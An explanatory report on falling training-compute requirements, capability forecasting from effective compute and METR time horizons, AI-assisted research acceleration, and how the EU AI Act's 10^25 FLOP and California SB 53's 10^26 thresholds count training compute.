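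Small trials can't always replace large ones. Epoch AI's survey quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas work only in large models. Reasoning training probably wouldn't have worked on GPT-2, and DeepSeek's early attempts at it on small models failed. A developer with little compute may therefore never learn that such an idea is good. Forethought adds that more compute makes these ideas easier to spot, because at a large enough scale even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM.

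Improving data also takes experiments. According to Patel and Han, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has remarked that many past improvements in pretraining data look like something automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. UltraFineWeb's makers, for example, trained its filter to recognise text that had improved earlier models. Some of the 12-fold gain from data therefore comes from compute used before the measured run began.

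Once a recipe is public, other developers can use it without repeating the search that produced it. DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning method along with R1, so its rivals could skip the failed runs that came before it. This is one reason rates of progress are so much higher for developers catching up than for those at the frontier, since a follower's training compute includes none of the compute the leader used to find out what works.

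## Forecasting capabilities from compute

Forecasters use efficiency rates like these to predict what future models will be able to do. A compute-based forecast has three steps:

1. Project training compute, which grows with spending and with the number of operations a dollar buys. If spending on the largest runs grows 2.9-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, training compute grows about fourfold.
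2. Multiply by the efficiency trend to get effective compute. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 12-fold.
3. Convert effective compute into a test score or another measure of ability, using the record of past models.

For a test score S, the whole forecast fits in one formula,

S(t) = S₀ + k · t · log₁₀(h · r)

where S₀ is today's best score, t is the number of years ahead, h is the yearly growth in training compute, r is the yearly gain in efficiency and k is the number of points that ten times more effective compute adds. Before reasoning models, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 6 points a year. If effective compute was growing 12-fold a year, k was about 5.6. A forecaster who expected training compute to grow only twofold a year from then on would predict 4.3 points a year.

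Other forecasts convert effective compute into the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the usual measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve,

p = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, T is the time the task takes a person and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With H at two hours and b at 1, the model would complete 67 per cent of one-hour tasks and 33 per cent of four-hour ones. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, since its testers don't know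 the project beforehand.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, built its model on time horizons. It used them to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe two huge weaknesses in the method. It isn't clear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the predicted date a great deal. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, by estimating how often the speed-up minus 1 doubles. With each doubling, a speed-up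 of 1.5 times would grow to 2, then 3, then 5.

All these conversions assume that the past relationship between effective compute and ability will continue. In 2024 that relationship seems to have changed.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI tested whether the rate of improvement on its index had changed, using the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

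Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so a fair test has to penalise the extra freedom. Epoch AI used the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2m − 2 ln P

where m is the number of values fitted and P is the probability of the data under the fit. Lower is better. One line scored 48.8 and two lines 43.6, which favours two lines by e^((48.8 − 43.6)/2), or about 13.5 to 1. A stricter criterion gave 5.7 to 1. The 90 per cent interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up but weak evidence about when.

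The best-fitting date for the change in slope is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which suggests they may not have caused it. But the method may explain the gap. It requires the two lines to meet, so it can fit a sudden jump in September 2024 only by starting the steeper line earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed that constraint and used a test closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then repeated the test from later dates. The four measures were Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics tests and a coding test called WeirdML. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and the rest predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other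 accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The figures of 6 and 14 points a year come from a later fit, with data up to September 2026.

A one-time jump in scores from reasoning training, with no change in the underlying pace, would explain only about a quarter of the gap between Claude Fable 5's score and the old trend. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above its line for other models in September 2024. If the old pace had resumed after that jump, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 148, compared with the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored.

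A series of one-off gains is harder to rule out. Over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more compute per answer, and then kept scaling all three. Each increase could have raised scores once, and together the increases would make the trend look steeper for as long as developers could continue them.

The choice of benchmarks is also a serious problem. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't targeted. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

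Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's o1-preview had a horizon of about 22 minutes in September 2024, and o1 had one of about 39 minutes that December. The leading models were thus passing the 30-minute mark at about the time the trend seemed to speed up, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from using human completion time as the scale. However, Epoch AI's index, which doesn't depend on human completion times, also sped up.

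The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. It found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but that individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### What a pretraining forecast would have missed

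Suppose a forecaster had extended Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning training on 27 February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5.

| Date | Projected best score | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 138.4 | 150.0 (GPT-5) |
| 11 December 2025 | 140.6 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| 9 June 2026 | 143.7 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |

On this projection, models would have reached 162.5 in about May 2029, almost three years later than they did. The comparison favors the forecaster, because the old line already includes better pretraining methods and ordinary post-training. Someone who looked only at the size of training runs would have expected GPT-5 to score below GPT-4.5, because GPT-5 very likely used less compute.

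The mistake was avoidable, because o1 had already scored 142.7 two months earlier. But forecasters who expected a lot from reinforcement learning sometimes made the opposite mistake. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) recalls reasonably strong arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning could bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The doubling time for time horizons did fall, from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, but there was no very large jump.

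*AI 2027* also overestimated the pace of early progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with the results and found that progress had gone at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent as more data came in.

### How quickly a fixed amount of compute loses its meaning

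The efficiency rate also determines how long a given amount of training compute keeps indicating the same ability. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it needs

C(t) = 10^26 / r^t

Setting this equal to 10^25 gives r^t = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln r

If r is 3, that is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. If r is 10, it is exactly one year. The table adds the two ends of the likely range in Epoch AI's survey.

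| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Time to fall to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 years 4 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 3 times | 2 years 1 month | 4 years 2 months |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50 times | 7 months | 14 months |

Scher's pair of Alibaba models was near the fast end, with a tenfold fall in seven and a half months.

The calculation assumes that r stays constant over time and is the same for every capability. This is unlikely, because the measured rates vary a lot between tests and between score levels. For example, the compute needed probably falls more slowly for knowledge of obscure facts than for competition mathematics, because a small model has less room to store facts.

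It also counts only the later developer's own training run, leaving out any teacher model and any longer reasoning when the model is used. The highest values of r come from developers catching up. If the original 10^26 FLOP model had never existed, or its developer had kept both the model and the methods secret, the version that needs less compute could take much longer to arrive.

Finally, the calculation applies to a fixed capability, such as giving a certain level of help with a cyberattack. It doesn't apply to the most capable models of the day, whose training compute may be rising while the compute needed to match last year's models falls.

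### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Whether r stays high depends partly on how long post-training can keep improving at its recent pace. The main argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning compute started very low and can't grow faster than total training compute for long. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute. The first tenfold increase raises total training compute by 9 per cent. The second brings the total to about twice its original level, and the third to about 11 times, which is more than a year's growth at the usual rate of fourfold a year.

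*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, relied on this argument. It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

Some companies may have reached that share early. Epoch AI estimates that o3's reinforcement learning took about 10 per cent as much compute as its pretraining, while a slide from xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4 implied 100 per cent for that model. But Grok 4 scored 146.9 on the index, just below o3's 147.1. If the slide is accurate, a large increase in reinforcement learning compute isn't enough to put a model ahead. The quality of its base model, tasks and rewards must also matter a good deal.

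A shortage of tasks that programs can check could also slow progress, since success in work such as choosing a research direction is hard to define or slow to confirm. METR included some work of this kind in its November 2026 tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

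Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is already enormous. He converted the best index score on 1 September into a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company gave a horizon of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times lower, and Google's gave about 9 minutes, which is 177 times lower. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

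Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from a different index, so the comparison doesn't directly test METR's measurements. Critics have objected that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two. But METR agrees with the general point. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than under automatic checks.

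METR's main trend showed no slowdown through most of 2026, though the predicted slowdown could still come in 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, the same pace as in early 2026. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. The paper also reports improvement on tasks that are hard to score, despite the weak results in evaluation design.

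### AI systems that help to train their successors

The main reason to expect post-training gains to continue is that models now do some of the work that produces them. They write training examples, build practice environments and grade attempts, as in Moonshot's pipelines for Kimi K2. They also write the code for experiments on new training methods. If a shortage of good tasks is limiting progress, models that can make tasks will help relieve that shortage.

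*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour in AI research, and better methods also depend on compute for experiments. Better methods account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

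METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a much higher estimate. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute and unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

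Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to combine it.

The public evidence fits more than one explanation. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's larger model from April 2026, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. Pretraining loss also fell in 2026, so some of the speed-up may come from better base models, whether or not AI helped build them.

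METR's estimate still had a large effect on forecasts. The AI Futures Project takes it to mean that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise be. Even in its most aggressive forecast in August, the project gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

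| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of the group's model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
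| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own reports. The earliest date also comes from a model in which the current speed-up was very unlikely, so it rests on a small and possibly unrepresentative share of the model's runs. When the group also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues call their attempt to explain the August model's error highly preliminary.

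AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April, had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Frequent revisions are reasonable when new evidence arrives, but they also suggest that policy shouldn't depend on any one of these dates.

If AI assistance speeds up efficiency gains as much as the group believes it speeds up overall progress (1.7 times), an efficiency gain of 3 times a year would become 3^1.7, or about 6.5 times a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability would then fall tenfold in about 15 months instead of 25. If the starting rate were 10 times a year, the tenfold fall would take 7 months instead of 12.

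## The European Union's 10^25 threshold

If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold every year or two, a fixed legal threshold gradually covers different models from those its drafters intended. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a fixed threshold but allows corrections. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

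### Article 51 and the duties that follow

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is normally considered general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

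Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. The law, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, puts a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission treats the definition as a moving standard, so a model that meets it one year might not meet it the next.

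Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties continue as long as the model is in use. Open-source models in this group also lose their exemption from some documentation rules.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before pretraining starts and to keep track of it afterwards. Later training by the same company counts as part of the same model's development, even after release. If a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it must notify the Commission.

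The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, with actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It doesn't accept safety measures as a reason, because in its view the model still poses the risks that those measures are meant to control. The duties apply while the Commission decides. They end if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

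The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but must give new reasons.

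Annex XIII matters a great deal for post-training because it lets the Commission consider a model's good data and high scores even when they took little compute. But the Commission has to find such models itself, since under the guidelines only crossing a compute threshold triggers the duty to notify. The Commission could add other triggers, or change the 10^25 figure, through a delegated act (secondary legislation adopted under powers in the main law).

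### What the Commission counts

The Act's preamble says cumulative compute includes pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve a model before deployment. The European Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

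| Compute used for | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other updates to the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded drafts | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
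| Training a reward model | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching researchers something | No |

Reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold because it updates the model's parameters, though the guidelines don't name it. The compute used to generate the model's attempts should count too, since the attempts contribute to its capabilities and are a kind of private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their Joint Research Centre study, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11, so leaving out generation would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. For a language model, generation takes only about a quarter of the compute if training uses every attempt.

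Because the rules treat merging and distillation differently, the same specialist training could put a model above the threshold in one case and leave it below in the other. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then makes ten specialists from it with 3 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning each. If it averages their weights into one model, the specialists' training counts, and the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it distils them into one model instead, as DeepSeek did with V4, the specialists are teachers. A literal reading of the exception then excludes their 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total stays near 8 × 10^24. The Commission might object that this training clearly contributed to the final model's capabilities, but the exception applies even when the teacher and the student are the same model.

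Providers can estimate compute from chip use or from the model's design, and the Commission accepts a 30 per cent margin of error. DeepSeek V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, so within that margin the true figure could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission rejected or left out several of the study's suggestions. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both estimates and take the geometric mean, which would have made it harder to choose the more convenient one. They also wanted to exclude most synthetic data, arguing that other developers can reuse it, though they acknowledged that the Act's preamble lists it. The Commission's rule is stricter on synthetic data and closer to current practice, since many developers now generate large private datasets for a single family of models.

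### When one company modifies another's model

Most companies that work with general-purpose models adapt someone else's, and a Commission spokesperson told The Stack that a small modification shouldn't bring all the duties of a provider. The legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission treats the modifying company as the provider of the new model if

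M > C₀ / 3

where C₀ is the training compute of the original model and M is the compute used to modify it. If the company can't find out or estimate C₀, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

A small curated fine-tune falls far below this limit. s1's fine-tuning took at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Its base model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, so the limit would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 50,000 times that maximum. Even fine-tuning on all 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples would stay far below it. The rule is based on the assumption that a larger modification changes a model more, which is a poor fit for s1, since 26 minutes of fine-tuning nearly doubled the model's score on competition mathematics.

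A large reinforcement learning run can reach the limit. Suppose a company takes an open model of Kimi K2's size, with 32 billion active parameters and 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, and trains it on 5 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts. At 8N operations per token, this takes about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 43 per cent of the original compute, so the company becomes a provider. If only the training passes count, at 6N per token, the figure is 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 32 per cent, and the company does not become a provider.

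The guidelines leave some doubt about which figure to use. For models without systemic risk, they define training compute more narrowly, as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Erben and colleagues would include the attempts, because they depend on the model's current state and are used directly to train it.

In this example the company would have only the ordinary duties, limited to its modification, because the new model's total is about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original model already has systemic risk, a company that modifies it beyond the limit also takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. But the limit is very high for a large model. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company could use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without passing the one-third limit. That is more than four times the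 compute used to pretrain Kimi K2.

The rule also leaves a gap just below the main threshold. A modification can take the total past 10^25 FLOP without exceeding a third of the original compute whenever

C₀ + C₀/3 > 10^25, that is, C₀ > 7.5 × 10^24

V4-Pro is in this range. If DeepSeek added 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to it, the total would be about 1.07 × 10^25 and DeepSeek would have to notify. If another company did the same training, it would use about 10 per cent of the original compute, which is below the one-third figure, so it wouldn't normally become a provider. Systemic-risk duties for the same model could therefore depend on which company did the extra training. The Commission could still step in, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

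The European Commission says few modifications may currently meet the criterion, but it expects the number to grow. Cursor's Composer 2, built on a Moonshot model, looks like an early case. Cursor executive Lee Robinson said in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as was used to train the original model, or about nine times the limit.

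### Gains that the count misses

Gains that need almost no compute barely raise a model's total, even when every stage of training is counted. DeepSeek's R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student were both at about a third of the threshold, while Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's o1, which R1 roughly matched, exceeded it. The EU can apply its systemic-risk rules to models like R1 and its student only by designating them.

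The rules work better when the compute goes into generating data. Training the hypothetical student in the section on distillation took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating text for it with the teacher took another 1.6 × 10^24, including discarded drafts. The EU count is therefore 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly double the compute for the student's own training, but it excludes the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher. If the developer published the synthetic text, it could, at least on a literal reading of the rules, also exclude the compute used to generate that text and report 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

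A developer may have duties under the Act for its teacher model even if it never sells that model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. A teacher that produces the training data for a company's commercial models could fit that description. This reading would cover the large teacher model but not its students, and it wouldn't help when a developer distils a rival's model.

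Compute used to run a finished model doesn't count toward the threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, lists the EU threshold as one of three regimes that attach no duty to this compute. Ansari gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. These figures are illustrative, but AlphaCode's results and the gap between direct and reasoning versions of Qwen3 also suggest that extra compute in use can make up for less training. Training a model to reason at length does count, although it may be a small part of the total.

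The count also omits human work, such as writing model answers. The Commission could consider this work when deciding whether to designate a model, because Annex XIII mentions the quality of the training data. But it would first need to know about the work, which developers rarely disclose.

### Enforcement and revision in late 2026

Providers' duties and the Commission's power to designate models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's main enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

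The Commission still depends on providers to report their own compute. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about compute and test results. The letter came from three civil-society groups, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Such requests concern how models behave and how companies manage them, which a compute figure can't show.

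EU legislators amended the Act in May 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the changes addressed problems such as missing technical standards and postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The consolidated text from late July still sets the presumption at 10^25 FLOP.

The number of models above the threshold has grown quickly. Epoch AI identified 33 that it estimated had used at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) dates the count to June 2025 and says the 33 models came from 12 developers. The total is very likely higher now. The count was uncertain even then, because Epoch AI had to infer many of the compute figures from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known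 compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI didn't use it for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, because the extra compute they use when answering may change how their scores relate to training compute.

The number of companies may matter more than the number of models. The Act's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to compliance. In a statement among artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted its safety chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Twelve developers is already close to the top of that range.

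Erben and colleagues, who were outside experts and not speaking for the Commission, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26. The change would have removed the presumption for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI put at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, although it was among the strongest models when it was released. The higher threshold might also keep the number of covered models small for only a few years, because Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030.

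Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold instead. If the compute needed for a fixed ability has fallen threefold each year since August 2024, a model could now reach the ability that required 10^25 FLOP then with about 8 × 10^23. If the compute needed has fallen tenfold each year, the model would need about 5 × 10^22, which is below the level at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose. A threshold that low would cover a huge number of models, most of them far behind the frontier. The Act aims at the most advanced models of the day, so the Commission has good reason not to keep lowering the threshold to match a fixed ability. But if the Commission raised the threshold, it would have to use its power of designation to cover more of the highly capable models trained with little compute.

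## California's 10^26 threshold and the frontier models below it

California's main AI safety law, Senate Bill 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times as high as the EU's. Unlike the European Commission, state officials cannot extend their rules to a capable model below the threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below California's threshold.

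### Who the law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers. A foundation model is one that learns from broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it during post-training.

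A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much compute on it. A large frontier developer, which has more duties, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
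| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Normally every three months |

All of these duties apply only to frontier models. If a large frontier developer trains a model using 9 × 10^25 operations, it needn't publish a transparency report for that model or report incidents involving it. The law only encourages developers to report incidents with other foundation models.

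The definitions also leave a gap when two companies share the training. Suppose one company pretrains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But whether a company is a frontier developer depends on the compute it has used itself, and neither company used 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, the model has no frontier developer, although a single company that did all the training would have been covered.

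The counting clause is much shorter than the EU's guidelines and doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions so that they still apply to models at the frontier. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two points but badly on the third as long as developers keep their compute totals secret. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

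### Where the figure came from

The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies training models above that level to tell the federal government about the training, their security measures and their safety tests. The threshold was higher than the training compute of every model then known, including GPT-4. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the figure was already in state bills.

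California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It had a separate limit for modified models, according to a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30% of 10^26, close to the share that the European Commission later chose for modifications. From 2027, a new state body could have changed the compute figures, although a model would still have had to cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 has no separate limit for fine-tuned models and doesn't give a state body the power to change the compute figure.

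Rijo lists New York alongside California at 10^26. The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause could have covered distilled models far below the main threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as legislation built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

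### The disclosure of 4 December

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate how much compute the company's models need. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives McCandlish's reasons for breaking with the industry's habit of secrecy. He acknowledged that disclosure had competitive downsides but thought the issue had become too important to keep quiet about. He thinks compute is a less accurate guide to the pace of frontier progress than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could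 speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow. He still regards compute as an essential input to AI research.

The total includes post-training, as McCandlish clarified on X, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026). Otherwise, Anthropic could have stayed below 10^26 only by leaving out a very large reinforcement learning run. Under California's counting clause, these models seem to fall below the threshold.

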